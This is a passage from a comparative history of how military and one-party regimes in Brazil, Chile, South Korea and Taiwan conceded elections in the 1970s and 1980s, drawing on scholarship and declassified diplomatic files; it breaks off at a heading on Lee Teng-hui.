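Alfred Stepan, who took part in the Wilson Center project, gave the best-known explanation of why Geisel opened the regime. In *Rethinking Military Politics* (1988), he argues that Brazil's rulers secured their power by strengthening the intelligence services, then found that these services threatened them. He treats the officers in government, the regular armed forces and the security apparatus as three groups with different interests.

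General Golbery do Couto e Silva founded the national intelligence service, the SNI, in 1964. In December 1968 the regime's decree AI-5 suspended habeas corpus in national security cases, which let the police and army hold and torture suspects indefinitely. They used these powers against a few small armed groups on the left and had largely destroyed them by 1974, but the interrogation centres, known as DOI-CODI, remained, along with the commanders who protected them.

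Golbery was now Geisel's chief of staff. In Stepan's account, the two men wanted to bring the security apparatus back under control but could not count on enough support in the army, so they looked for allies outside it. They eased press censorship, let the MDB campaign more freely and talked to bishops and editors. When such people complained about torture, they gave the president information that his own services hid, and a reason to act against them. Stepan calls this the "Courtship of Civil Society". President Geisel was himself the kind of officer O'Donnell and Schmitter describe, who wants civilians to restrain the security services.

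Some of the evidence fits this well. In 1975 interrogators tried to make Marco Antônio Tavares Coelho, a Communist leader and former congressman, confess that Golbery had helped his party. Pitts cites this as an example of the security services' paranoia, but it also shows that they were willing to collect evidence against the president's closest adviser.

There were also other motives. *Samuel P. Huntington, Brazilian 'Decompression' and Democracy* (Pereira, 2021) traces the idea of an opening to the previous government, the most repressive of the five. In October 1972 that government's chief of staff, João Leitão de Abreu, discussed it with Huntington, who came away believing that Leitão de Abreu and the finance minister both saw a need to end the worst repression. (Pereira thinks Huntington himself had little influence, since later governments ignored his main recommendations.) Leitão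 de Abreu was a civilian with ambitions of his own, so his interest probably did not come from fear of the security services.

The armed forces also had a financial reason to leave government. Stepan and Fitzpatrick (1985), in *Civil-Military Relations and Democracy*, report that at least five serving generals and admirals complained that military budgets had shrunk since 1974. These officers thought the armed forces could lobby better from outside government. Stepan found this argument so odd that he checked the figures, which showed that military spending had fallen from 1.4% of national income in 1972 to 0.7% in 1981. High inflation makes such figures unreliable, but even if Brazil had spent twice as much, its share would have been well below those of Argentina, Chile and Uruguay.

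### Geisel's opening, 1974–1978

Geisel wanted the MDB to do respectably in the congressional elections of November 1974, so that ARENA's victory would look genuine. The MDB campaigned on wages and the cost of living, and free television time let it reach voters it could not otherwise afford to. Its Senate candidate in São Paulo, Orestes Quércia, trailed by 75% to 7% in an April poll but led by 61% to 33% on the eve of the election. The MDB won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake and 160 of the 364 seats in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, so ARENA lost the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution.

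Figueiredo, who then headed the SNI, complained that the people did not know how to vote. When Geisel's secretary sneered at the electorate, Golbery replied that voters would get better with practice.

The security services blamed the banned Communist Party, which had helped some MDB candidates. They arrested about 2,000 actual or suspected communists in 1975. On 25 October Vladimir Herzog, a director at São Paulo's public television station, reported voluntarily to the DOI-CODI for questioning and died there the same day. The army called his death a suicide. Eight thousand people attended an ecumenical service for him in the city's cathedral, despite military checkpoints. In January 1976 another prisoner, the metalworker Manoel Fiel Filho, died at the DOI-CODI, and Geisel dismissed the army commander in São Paulo.

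This is the best example of the process Stepan describes, because the outcry over Herzog's death had made another one much harder for the army to excuse. But Geisel also used AI-5 to purge ten politicians in 1975 and 1976, and the campaign against the Communists took place while he was president. A CIA memorandum of April 1974 reports that he agreed to let the army go on executing "dangerous subversives", provided Figueiredo approved each case. He seems to have cared more about controlling the security apparatus than about stopping it.

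In April 1977 the MDB used its new strength to block a judicial reform that did not restore habeas corpus. Geisel closed Congress for two weeks and rewrote the rules by decree. Governors would still be chosen indirectly, and so would a third of the senators. The state colleges that chose them favoured the rural areas ARENA controlled. Geisel also lowered the majority required for a constitutional amendment from two-thirds to one-half. Golbery told the British ambassador that the MDB could win power one day, "so long as they played the game".

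British diplomats concluded that the opening was over, but Fleischer, in *Brazilian elections 1980s*, thinks the government was securing its position so that it could liberalize faster in 1979. Later events support Fleischer, although a government that simply feared losing the next election would have done much the same.

Geisel may also have needed to reassure the army before he confronted his main rival there. General Sílvio Frota, the army minister, opposed the opening and hoped to be the next president. Geisel dismissed him at a short meeting on 12 October 1977. Frota summoned the army's senior commanders, but by the usual account the president's aides met them at the airport and took them to the palace. Each commander had to guess what the others would do, as in Przeworski's tipping argument. Geisel made sure they heard from him first, and nobody moved troops to support Frota.

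Geisel then made Figueiredo his successor, and the electoral college confirmed him in October 1978 by 355 votes to 226. The MDB had nominated another general in the hope of dividing the army. AI-5 expired at the end of the year, and milder emergency powers written into the constitution replaced it.

### Strikes, new parties and a bomb

Bishops, lawyers and editors mostly asked the government to respect the law. Industrial workers wanted higher wages, and in May 1978 car workers in the suburbs of São Paulo went on strike even though the law made legal strikes almost impossible. Bigger strikes followed in 1979 and 1980, led by Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, later Brazil's president. The government took control of his union and jailed him in 1980, while Catholic parishes collected food for strikers and lent them meeting places.

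The 1980 strike collapsed after 41 days, but some opposition politicians had defended the strikers in Congress and on the streets. Pitts sees their support as the point where members of the political elite, many of whom had welcomed the coup because they feared popular mobilization, began to accept such mobilization.

The government meanwhile tried to divide its opponents. An amnesty in August 1979 let exiled politicians come home, and that November Congress abolished the two parties and allowed new ones. ARENA stayed largely together as the Democratic Social Party (PDS). The MDB became the PMDB, but it now had to compete with Lula's Workers' Party (PT) and the PDT, led by the returned exile Leonel Brizola.

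On 30 April 1981 a bomb exploded in a car at Riocentro, a convention centre in Rio de Janeiro where thousands of people were attending a May Day concert. It killed an army sergeant and injured the captain beside him. Both men worked for the DOI-CODI and had evidently meant the bomb for the concert, but the army's inquiry blamed the left and Figueiredo punished nobody. Golbery resigned in August, and Leitão de Abreu replaced him.

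Riocentro supports Stepan's claim that the security services were a real threat to the opening. It also counts against the idea that outside allies let a president control the security services. Figueiredo had a freer press and a stronger opposition to back him than Geisel had in 1976, but he still did not act against the services.

In November 1982 Brazilians elected their governors directly for the first time since 1965. The government made voters choose the same party for every office, expecting its strength in small towns to help its candidates for governor. In São Paulo the rule instead helped the opposition PMDB win town halls, because people who wanted its candidate for governor, André Franco Montoro, had to vote for its mayors too. The party went from 41 town halls to more than 300. Opposition parties won ten of the 22 governorships. The PDS, the government's party, took 235 of 479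 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, just short of a majority.

### The campaign for direct elections

In March 1983 Dante de Oliveira, a new PMDB congressman, proposed an amendment to let voters choose Figueiredo's successor. It needed 320 votes in the Chamber, because the government had restored the two-thirds rule in 1982, a few months before it lost its majority there.

The first rally, in São Paulo in November 1983, drew only 15,000 people. The opposition governors then actively backed the campaign, which became known as *Diretas Já* ("direct elections now"). They paid for publicity and made public transport free on rally days, so the 1982 elections had made protest cheaper as well as safer. At least 300,000 people came to a São Paulo rally in January 1984, and about a million to one in Rio on 10 April. Six days later, an estimated 1.3 to 1.7 million people filled the centre of São Paulo,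 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984). Neighbourhood groups held mock elections, and students staged a football match in which "Maluf", a PDS presidential hopeful, carried the ball in his arms and the "IMF" refereed, but his side still lost 4–3.

A poll cited by Veiga (2024) found that 84% of Brazilians wanted to vote for president. Three-quarters of the PDS mayors in the state of São Paulo had signed a manifesto in favour of direct elections, and the party's national president, José Sarney, said he would not enforce discipline in the congressional vote. According to *‘One million’ at rally in Rio* (1984), a dispatch in the New Zealand newspaper Press, members of the ruling party spoke at the Rio rally, and billboards in city squares showed how many deputies and senators had promised to vote yes.

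Figueiredo responded with his own amendment, which put off direct elections until 1988. *Na Vespera da emenda das diretas* (1984), a column from the day before the vote, describes him pressing PDS deputies in person and by telephone. He also placed Brasília under emergency rule, and the Global Nonviolent Action Database records that the government cut live radio and television coverage.

The Chamber voted in the early hours of 26 April. The figures in Congresso em Foco's *Diretas já: 40 anos de uma derrota legislativa com sabor de vitória* give this breakdown:

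| | PDS | Other parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 55 | 243 | 298 |
| Against | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Abstaining | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Absent | 112 | 1 | 113 |

The direct-elections amendment failed by 22 votes. An absence had the same effect as a vote against, so PDS deputies could help Figueiredo by staying away, without openly opposing what most of their voters wanted. Under Geisel's 1977 rule, the 298 votes it received would have been enough in the Chamber, though the Senate would still have had to agree. EBC's *Twenty years ago, a clamor for direct elections* (2004) recounts that the military commander of Brasília rode a white horse outside and struck cars with his riding whip because their drivers were honking for direct elections.

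### Generals or crowds?

Share and Mainwaring, like Huntington, classified Brazil's transition as led by the regime. Pitts places Stepan's work among the studies that give the generals most of the credit, and contrasts these studies with a large literature on unions, the Church and other movements. Jean Rossiaud, a writer in the second group, argued that social movements and civil organizations built Brazil's democracy.

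The two readings fit different years. Up to 1978, Geisel could answer a defeat by changing the rules, as he did in 1977. The MDB's 1974 victory did not speed up his timetable, and the big strikes came after he had committed to ending AI-5. Public criticism from lawyers and the Church probably made that decision easier, but it is hard to argue that it forced him.

Figueiredo was in a weaker position. He no longer had AI-5, so he could not close Congress and govern by decree without staging something close to a new coup. After 1982 he could still block constitutional amendments but lacked the votes to pass his own. The rallies did not win direct elections in 1984, but they showed politicians in the government's own party that being associated with the government had become dangerous.

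### The government party splits

The choice now went back to the electoral college, whose 686 members came from Congress and the state legislatures. The PDS had a majority there. The Christian Science Monitor's *No early return to democracy in Brazil* said change would come from "the negotiating tables". Pitts reports that an opposition candidate needed 29 defectors to win.

Figueiredo was ill and tired of his party's quarrels, and in December 1983 he had announced that the PDS could pick its own presidential candidate. Tancredo Neves, the PMDB governor of Minas Gerais, predicted "a fight with sickles in a dark room". In August 1984 the PDS convention nominated Paulo Maluf, whom Figueiredo thought corrupt. Maluf had courted the delegates much as he had in 1978, when he became governor of São Paulo against the wishes of both Geisel and Figueiredo. For that contest he had spent a year visiting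 the delegates to the ARENA convention, often staying in their homes, while the official candidate expected them to obey.

Many PDS leaders would not accept Maluf as the party's candidate. Sarney had already resigned as party president, and he and Vice President Aureliano Chaves joined other dissidents in what became the Liberal Front. They agreed to support Neves, who took Sarney as his running mate. On 15 January 1985 the electoral college chose Neves over Maluf by 480 votes to 180.

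Pitts concludes that the regime fell because it lost the politicians who had supported it, rather than because the generals were committed to democracy or the crowds brought it down. This describes the last step well, but 55 PDS deputies had already broken ranks in April, after three months of rallies had given them a strong reason to do so. Maluf's nomination gave politicians another reason to leave, and the evidence does not show which mattered more to those who did.

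The army could also accept the result. In January 1983, long before the rallies or the split, its minister, Walter Pires, had told a friend that the military might support Neves as a consensus candidate. Stepan and Fitzpatrick judged that the armed forces left power with their internal structures largely intact, mainly thanks to Geisel, but with less prestige than at any time between 1889 and 1964.

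Neves fell ill on the eve of his inauguration and died on 21 April, so Sarney, who had led the government's party until the previous June, became president. In May the Chamber voted 458 to 0 to restore direct presidential elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Approves Direct Elections*. Voters chose a president in 1989, a year later than Figueiredo had proposed.

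## Why did Chile's junta refuse to overturn Pinochet's defeat?

On 5 October 1988 Chileans voted on whether General Augusto Pinochet should govern for another eight years, and a majority voted no. Declassified US files and the memoirs of one of his colleagues indicate that Pinochet wanted to override the result that same night, and that the other members of the junta refused. The split in Chile occurred among the commanders in a single meeting, whereas Brazil's generals had lost control over several years as politicians in their own party deserted them.

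### Four commanders with a veto

The heads of the army, navy, air force and Carabineros (the national police) overthrew Salvador Allende's elected government on 11 September 1973. In the usual account, Pinochet, who commanded the army, soon reduced this junta to a body that simply approved his decisions. He took the presidency, removed rivals through promotions and retirements, and introduced a constitution in 1980 to keep himself in office.

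Barros (2002), in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, disputes this with unusually good evidence, including verbatim transcripts of the junta's secret sessions that a retired officer lent him. The transcripts and the junta's legislative files show that in 1974 and 1975 the commanders fought over how to divide power and then wrote rules for it. Pinochet got the presidency, but the commanders could legislate only by unanimous vote. Any one of them could therefore block a law, including one that would abolish his own veto.

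These rules protected the commanders only from each other. Barros finds that no institution could restrain the commanders when they agreed, and the courts failed to protect people from the mass repression that followed the coup.

Pinochet later tried to take both executive and legislative power. The navy and air force commanders resisted, and the 1980 constitution was the resulting compromise. It left the junta unchanged, so to outsiders it seemed only to prolong Pinochet's rule, but it also set a timetable. Pinochet would be president until March 1989. Before then, the commanders had to name a single candidate for the next eight-year term, whom voters would accept or reject. If voters rejected him, Pinochet and the junta would stay for one more year and then give way to an elected president and congress.

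In *Dictatorship and the Rule of Law* (2003), Barros argues that a form of the rule of law operated inside the regime, particularly in its last nine years. Political theorists have long argued that a dictatorship can't bind itself, because whoever makes the rules can change them. Barros accepts this for a single ruler, but argues that where several people must agree to change a rule, it survives as long as one of them wants to keep it.

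This explains well why nobody repealed the timetable. It is less clear why Pinochet could not ignore it, since he commanded the army and no outside body enforced the unanimity rule. Having several commanders is also not enough by itself, since Argentina's 1976 junta shared power among three services and never committed itself to a vote.

Barros also uses Chile to dispute the claim, made by Geddes and others, that military regimes are short-lived unless one person dominates them. The Chilean regime lasted sixteen and a half years, nearly twice the average for military regimes in Geddes's data. If Barros is right about the junta, no one person dominated the regime.

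### An election that was hard to steal

The 1980 constitution created a Constitutional Court, which reviewed the main election laws before they took effect. In 1985 the junta sent it a bill on the electoral tribunal, the body that certifies results. Under the bill, the tribunal would have started work only with the first congressional elections, so it would not have supervised the plebiscite. The Court ruled that the tribunal had to supervise the plebiscite, and the junta complied.

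*How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It* (Verdugo 2021) explains why the regime obeyed rulings against it. Verdugo argues that a ruler weighs the losses from obeying a court against those from defying it. The judges based their decisions on the regime's own constitution, so defying them would have discredited the document that gave Pinochet his legal claim to rule, and might have divided his supporters. Verdugo calls this a "constitutional paradox". He does not present the judges as champions of democracy, and notes that some of their other decisions served the regime.

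Pinochet may also have accepted the rulings because he expected to win an honest vote and saw little risk in letting judges check it. Days before the vote, the U.S. Embassy in Santiago's *The Chilean Plebiscite* (1988) reported that decision makers in both camps were convinced they would win. If he accepted them for that reason, he made the kind of mistake that Przeworski's liberalization game requires.

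The rules made it hard to commit fraud undetected. Citizens voted at 22,278 polling tables, and 194 regional boards added up the results. The Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones, made up of three Supreme Court judges and a lawyer, then compared the records from both levels. Its minutes, *Sentencia Plebiscito 1988* (1988), record that it decided 22 complaints and often recounted the ballots.

None of this would have helped if the opposition had boycotted the plebiscite. Many opponents had denounced the constitution as illegitimate, and voting meant accepting its rules. The junta had cancelled the electoral registers in 1973, and when they reopened in 1987, opposition volunteers had to persuade people to register even though they feared reprisals and expected fraud. More than 7.4 million people registered. In February 1988 fourteen parties formed a coalition for the No. Kornbluh (2013) reports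 in *Oscars* that the National Democratic Institute, an American organization, provided about $1.6 million for registration, polling, media advice and a parallel count of the votes. From that August the government had to give each side fifteen minutes of free television a night.

### A plan to cancel the vote

The other commanders' support for Pinochet had been weakening. The Los Angeles Times' *Cracks Appear in Chile's Ruling Junta* described the first public break, by air force commander Fernando Matthei, in 1986. According to the Wikipedia article *1988 Chilean presidential referendum*, the heads of the navy, air force and police wanted a civilian candidate. They nevertheless nominated Pinochet on 30 August 1988.

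Parts of the army had already decided that the No must not win. A CIA cable of May 1988, which Kornbluh quotes, gives a reason: officers feared that a civilian government would help the United States pursue the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former foreign minister, and other abuses. (The regime's 1978 amnesty did not cover that case.)

On 30 September, with the No ahead in the polls, Ambassador Harry Barnes warned Washington that a coup by the government might be imminent. According to his summary of the plan, Pinochet would do nothing if the Yes was winning, rely on fraud and coercion if the race was very close, and use violence to stop the process if the No was clearly winning. In a cable the day before, Barnes had reported that the U.S. Embassy in Santiago thought a coup unlikely but would not rule one out.

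The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chile* (1988), written the day before the vote, reports that Pinochet's close supporters planned to stage violence in the hope that the radical left would retaliate, then declare a state of emergency and suspend the vote. The analysts expected the other commanders to resist, because they were personally and institutionally committed to the constitution, and most army officers to accept a No unless there was massive violence.

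The United States then warned nearly everyone it could reach in the regime. In the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Minister Garcia-Ambassador Barnes Discussion* (1988), Barnes's talking points for the Chilean foreign minister attribute the information to senior army generals. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified files, Brigadier General Jorge Zincke had also leaked the plan indirectly to an election-monitoring group, which told the embassy. Britain passed on similar messages at Washington's request.

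### The night of 5 October

Early in the evening the government announced that the Yes was ahead, then stopped its hourly reports. The opposition's count showed the No winning by 62% to 37% in early returns, according to its campaign manager, Genaro Arriagada.

A military informant later told the CIA that the delay was deliberate. The interior ministry was to announce a false lead for the Yes side and call its voters into the streets to celebrate. When the opposition reacted, the army would restore order and suspend the plebiscite. The plan depended on clashes, but the informant said the Carabineros refused an order to lift the cordon that kept demonstrators out of central Santiago.

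The government had also cut the other junta members off from the official results, which came over the army's network. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* reports that they had to rely on the No campaign's figures. Around midnight the navy commander, José Toribio Merino, was about to go to bed, but the others insisted on seeing Pinochet.

As Matthei arrived at La Moneda, the presidential palace, he told reporters that the No appeared to have won. The US report describes this as a deliberate move to limit Pinochet's options.

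The meeting began at 1:05 a.m. The interior minister, Sergio Fernández, tried to argue that 43% was really a win. Pinochet was angry and had a document ready to sign that would give him extraordinary powers. He spoke of using them to have the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused. When Pinochet asked again, Matthei told him that he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. Pinochet then turned to Rodolfo Stange of the Carabineros and Humberto Gordon, who represented the army on the junta, and they refused too. The meeting was so tense that another general in the room collapsed with the start of a heart attack.

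### Where the accounts conflict

Kornbluh writes that Pinochet summoned the junta to the meeting, but according to the Defense Intelligence Agency report, the other commanders demanded to see him. If the report is right, they had decided to confront him before he showed them any document.

The report is also marked as unevaluated intelligence and dates from about three weeks after the event. Part of it clearly comes from Matthei, who told the source that his mission was "to defuse the bomb". The account makes him the hero and does not record Merino's answer. Matthei's memoirs, as described in MercoPress' *Pinochet's 1988 coup attempt* (2003), also portray Pinochet as wanting to ignore the result, but they are not independent confirmation because the report came partly from Matthei. Ricardo Lagos, an opposition leader in 1988 and later president, said that he and others knew of Pinochet's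 intentions at the time. His statement supports the existence of the plan better than the details of the meeting.

Pinochet's personal role in planning the violence is also less certain than the National Security Archive suggests by calling the plot his. The intelligence summary of 4 October names only close supporters. Barnes told the foreign minister that "the highest levels of government" had approved the plan, a phrase that could include Pinochet but does not name him.

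### The result

The electoral tribunal's final figures were:

| | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No | 3,967,579 | 54.71% |
| Yes | 3,119,110 | 43.01% |
| Spoiled | 94,594 | 1.31% |
| Blank | 70,660 | 0.97% |

Only 2.39% of registered voters abstained. The No won in eleven of the thirteen regions, including Aysén, where the Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones found it ahead by seven votes.

Pinochet appeared on television the next evening in uniform, after a month in civilian clothes. Barros (2002) recounts in *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile* that Pinochet told Chileans they had rejected only a person and that the constitutional timetable still stood. He kept the presidency for another seventeen months. In November 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), a minister confirmed that Pinochet would not stand in the election planned for December 1989.

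### Why the commanders refused

The junta refused partly because a No victory did its members little harm. The U.S. Embassy in Santiago judged that the armed forces wanted legitimacy for the system they had built and thought it would protect their interests whatever the result. That system gave them a permanent place in politics through provisions such as appointed senators, although they had to bargain over some of the terms in 1989. By contrast, the document Pinochet wanted the junta to sign would have given him powers that the navy and air force had denied him before 1980.

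Przeworski's threshold for repression shows how Pinochet's and Matthei's incentives differed. The threshold is (*T* − *I*)/(*N* − *I*), where *T*, *I* and *N* are the values a leader places on a transition, an insurrection and a harsher dictatorship. Suppose, as an illustration, that both men value an insurrection at 0. If Pinochet values a harsher dictatorship at 4 and a transition at 1, he should choose repression whenever he gives it more than a 25% chance of success. If Matthei values Pinochet's harsher dictatorship at 1 and a transition at 2, his threshold is 200%, so he should refuse even if he is certain that repression would work.

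The count ruled out the easier option of falsifying the result, which was the second branch of the plan Barnes described. A few officials can falsify a close result, but Pinochet had lost by nearly twelve points, the opposition had its own figures, and judges would check the records. That left him with an open coup, which needed the cooperation of other services. The commanders also learned from the count what his government was hiding from them. Once Matthei had spoken to the press, each commander knew that the others knew. Casper and Tyson think this kind of public signal makes insiders act together.

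The opposition helped by giving the army no pretext, which made a plan that depended on riots hard to carry out. The No campaign avoided threatening the armed forces, and the embassy thought even the Communists were keeping a promise to avoid violence before the vote.

The right-wing parties had reasons of their own to accept defeat. Sergio Onofre Jarpa, who led the largest of them, Renovación Nacional, conceded on television that night, before the government did. Within days his party published proposals for constitutional reform. Politicians who had just seen the Yes vote win 43% could expect to do well in a competitive election, and a coup would have prevented that election. These electoral prospects probably mattered more to civilians than to the commanders, and nobody mentions them in the accounts of the meeting.

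The effect of foreign pressure is the hardest to judge. The warnings were blunt and may have made some army officers hesitate. But American analysts expected the other commanders to oppose overturning the vote anyway, and the surviving files are American, so they naturally record what Americans did. Foreign money for voter registration and the parallel count probably had more effect than the warnings, since the junta members themselves used the opposition's figures.

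### A split over obeying the rules

The commanders who stopped Pinochet from overturning his defeat had nominated him five weeks earlier. They had wanted the regime to win, preferably with a civilian candidate, but split with him over whether to obey a rule that all the services had accepted in 1980. They don't fit the usual picture of softliners, who want an opening and look for allies outside the regime to get one. O'Donnell and Schmitter's claim that transitions begin with a division inside the regime holds here only if that division can be an old quarrel over who holds power.

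The opposition could not have defeated the army, and in the mid-1980s Pinochet had used troops against mass protests in Santiago's slums without losing the other commanders' support. Commanders can dismiss a crowd as a noisy minority, but it is much harder to dismiss almost four million ballots that judges have checked. Still, a clear result is not always enough to remove a military government. Burma's generals lost an election heavily in 1990 and stayed in power. They had suspended the constitution two years earlier, so no officer had a stake in its rules.

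## Why did the rulers of South Korea and Taiwan concede free elections?

Chile's commanders gave up power after their candidate lost a vote, whereas the ruling parties of South Korea and Taiwan agreed to free presidential elections and then won them. South Korea's Democratic Justice Party gave way in June 1987, after almost three weeks of nationwide protests. Taiwan's Kuomintang (KMT), the Chinese Nationalist Party, opened the political system in steps between 1986 and 1996, and protests never came close to forcing it from office.

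### A split that failed, 1979–80

An earlier split between hardliners and softliners in South Korea had ended in a new dictatorship. *If At First You Don't Succeed* describes the autumn of 1979, when the economy was heading towards recession and workers, students and churches were protesting against President Park Chung-hee. Some of Park's subordinates wanted to use force and others wanted to compromise, and in October his intelligence chief killed him. A provisional government promised democratic elections. About six months later General Chun Doo-hwan took control by force, and in May 1980 soldiers killed some two hundred protesters in Gwangju.

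Chun kept Park's method of choosing presidents, an electoral college that the government could easily manipulate. But his constitution limited him to one seven-year term, so he had to hand over power in February 1988.

### From the April halt to the June protests

The opposition did unexpectedly well in the 1985 parliamentary elections, and its main demand was direct presidential elections. Chun let parliament discuss this in 1986. On 13 April 1987 he ended the talks, saying that "time has run out", and announced that the electoral college would pick his successor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Leader Cuts Off Talks on New Charter*. The Reagan administration had hoped to coax the country towards democracy, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Plan to Coax S. Korea to Democracy Shattered* (1987) reported that the administration had no fallback.

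In January police had tortured a student, Park Jong-chul, to death while trying to find out where another activist was. They claimed he had collapsed when an officer banged on a desk. On 18 May a group of Catholic priests revealed that officials had covered up part of the case. Opposition politicians, churches and student groups then formed a coalition and called rallies for 10 June, the day the Democratic Justice Party was to nominate Roh Tae-woo for president. Roh was Chun's close friend and had helped him seize power.

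Cho (2024), in *Seeds of Mobilization*, puts the crowds at about 240,000 people in 22 cities on 10 June, 1.5 million in 16 cities on 18 June, and 1.8 million in 33 cities on 26 June. Other counts for the last date are closer to one million. Cho traces this capacity for protest to the factories and universities that grew under the dictatorship.

Who protested also mattered. Students had rioted every spring since Gwangju, and shopkeepers usually lost patience with them after a few days. This time office workers joined in, and Koreans nicknamed them the "necktie brigade". People also protested in towns where there had been little protest before.

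### The troops that stayed in barracks

Chun came within hours of declaring martial law. One of the most detailed accounts is an interview that Thomas Dunlop, then political counsellor at the US embassy in Seoul, gave in 1996, which appears in ADST's *Avoiding Martial Law in South Korea, 1987* (2013). (ADST is an American archive of diplomats' recollections.)

On 17 June the White House approved a letter from President Reagan that urged Chun to keep his promise to step down and warned of severe strain on the alliance if he cancelled the elections. The next day the Foreign Ministry said that Chun would not receive the American ambassador, James Lilley, and suggested that the embassy post the letter. Dunlop shouted over the telephone, and about an hour later the foreign minister offered an appointment for 19 June.

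That night the police chief in Busan, the country's second-largest city, said his men were too tired to go on and asked Seoul for soldiers. Around the same time Chun decided on martial law and told his prime minister to prepare a declaration for midnight on the 19th. Lilley spent about two hours at the presidential palace and told Chun that martial law would be a disaster. In the early evening the radio announced that the prime minister's speech had been cancelled.

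Dunlop does not claim that Lilley alone changed Chun's mind. He later learned that several of Chun's top commanders had given Chun the same advice, and his best guess is that the combined pressure was more than Chun could withstand. Dunlop took part in the events but was recalling them nine years later, and Lilley was the only American in the room. But he plays down his own side's part, which makes his account more believable.

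Several things had changed since 1980. Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games in 1988, and another massacre would have put them at risk. The protests were spread over many cities, whereas in May 1980 the army could concentrate on Gwangju. Dunlop thought it unclear whether all the soldiers would follow Chun. In Przeworski's model, doubts about the soldiers lower the ruler's estimate *r* of the probability that repression will work. The Olympics and the American warning lower the value *N* of a harsher dictatorship, which raises the threshold that *r* must pass. All of these pushed Chun toward concession, so we can't tell from this episode which was decisive.

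Whether the soldiers would have obeyed in 1987 was never tested. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, troops went to parliament as ordered, but KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that lawmakers got past them and voted the decree down within hours, and that the Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. A court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection; in November the Supreme Court called the decree unconstitutional in a related case, and an appeals court is due to rule on Yoon's sentence on 26 January 2027, according to News' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026).

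### Did Roh break with Chun?

The dispute continued after Chun called off the troops, because he had still not conceded direct elections. He met the opposition leader Kim Young-sam on 24 June, but the talks failed. The largest marches of the month took place two days later.

On 29 June Roh announced that he accepted the opposition's main demand. His declaration had eight points:

- direct presidential elections under an amended constitution
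- a new election law to make the contest fair
- an amnesty for political prisoners, and the return of the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung to politics
- stronger protection of basic rights, including habeas corpus
- a free press
- more self-government for localities and in education
- a political climate of dialogue and compromise
- social reform

Roh added that he would give up his candidacy and his party posts if Chun refused. Chun accepted on 1 July.

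To the public, Roh's announcement looked like a softliner defying a hardliner. Chun's circle later said that Chun had already decided to accept direct elections and that the two men had agreed Roh would present them as his own idea. Roh's supporters gave Roh the credit. Each side wanted to be remembered for bringing democracy to South Korea, so neither account is reliable.

The circumstances suggest that Roh's proposal was partly staged. Roh owed his nomination to Chun, and it would be surprising if Chun had accepted the proposal within two days without knowing about it beforehand. Both men also benefited, because a candidate who seemed to have stood up to an unpopular president had a better chance with voters. But Chun may have accepted quickly because he had already ruled out using troops and had few other options.

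If they did stage it, the important split was the mid-June one over sending in the army, and the main evidence for it here is Dunlop's remark about the commanders. They were advising against a risky operation, much as Chile's junta members refused one sixteen months later. Nothing in Dunlop's account suggests that the South Korean commanders were asking for democracy.

Blue Roof Politics' *Can the June 29 Declaration Serve as Inspiration for Yoon?* describes the declaration as effectively a negotiated surrender. "Surrender" fits better than "negotiated", since the talks between Chun and Kim Young-sam had failed and the regime announced its terms alone. The parties bargained afterwards, when they drafted a new constitution over the summer, which voters approved in October.

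### A victory with 36.6% of the vote

The amnesty for Kim Dae-jung was a real concession, and it was also useful to Roh. Kim Dae-jung and Kim Young-sam had been rivals since 1970, and once both were free to run for president, both did. The result on 16 December 1987, with a turnout of 89%, was:

| Candidate | Position | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Roh Tae-woo | Ruling party | 36.6% |
| Kim Young-sam | Opposition | 28.0% |
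| Kim Dae-jung | Opposition | 27.1% |
| Kim Jong-pil | Former prime minister under Park | 8.1% |

Roh won with 36.6% of the vote because there was no second round and the two opposition leaders split 55% between them. A single opposition candidate would probably have won, although he would not have kept all of those votes. Support was strongly regional. Kim Dae-jung won over 90% of the vote in Gwangju and under 10% in Busan, Kim Young-sam's base, and some of Kim Young-sam's voters might have preferred Roh to Kim Dae-jung.

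Kwon argues in *Regionalism in South Korea* that these regional loyalties were bad for democracy in general but helped the transition, because they turned a confrontation of principle between democrats and authoritarians into a more pragmatic contest between politicians with regional followings. Roh's party lost its parliamentary majority in 1988, and he restored it in 1990 by merging with the parties of Kim Young-sam and Kim Jong-pil. Kim Young-sam won the presidency in 1992 as the merged party's candidate.

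### Taiwan: Chiang Ching-kuo opens the system

The KMT had governed Taiwan since the 1940s and had kept it under martial law since 1949, when the party lost the Chinese civil war and retreated there. Because the KMT still claimed to be the government of all China, the members of parliament mainland voters had elected in the late 1940s kept their seats for four decades. One chamber, the National Assembly, elected the president. Voters in Taiwan chose local officials and, from 1969, a small but growing number of additional members of parliament.

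New parties were illegal, so opponents ran as independents and called themselves *tangwai*, "outside the party". In 1977 a voter in the town of Zhongli said he had seen the KMT rigging the election, and a riot followed. After a rally in Kaohsiung in December 1979 turned violent, the government jailed the movement's leaders. Opposition candidates, some of them the prisoners' wives and lawyers, soon began winning seats again.

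On 28 September 1986 the *tangwai* founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) in defiance of the law. By the usual account, security officials were ready to make arrests, but President Chiang Ching-kuo, son of the KMT's long-time leader Chiang Kai-shek, refused to allow them. In October he told the *Washington Post* that he intended to end martial law, and he did so on 15 July 1987.

Chiang Ching-kuo's reasons for not arresting the leaders of the opposition party have to be inferred. He was gravely ill and had already said that no member of his family would succeed him. The United States had broken off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, and in 1984 men working for Taiwan's military intelligence had murdered Henry Liu, a critical biographer of Chiang, in California. After that, arresting the whole leadership of a peaceful party would have further damaged Taiwan's standing in Washington,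 on which it depended for arms.

Chiang Ching-kuo liberalized Taiwan without democratizing it. People could organize and publish far more freely, but the old members of parliament kept their seats and still chose the president.

### Lee Teng-hui and his outside allies

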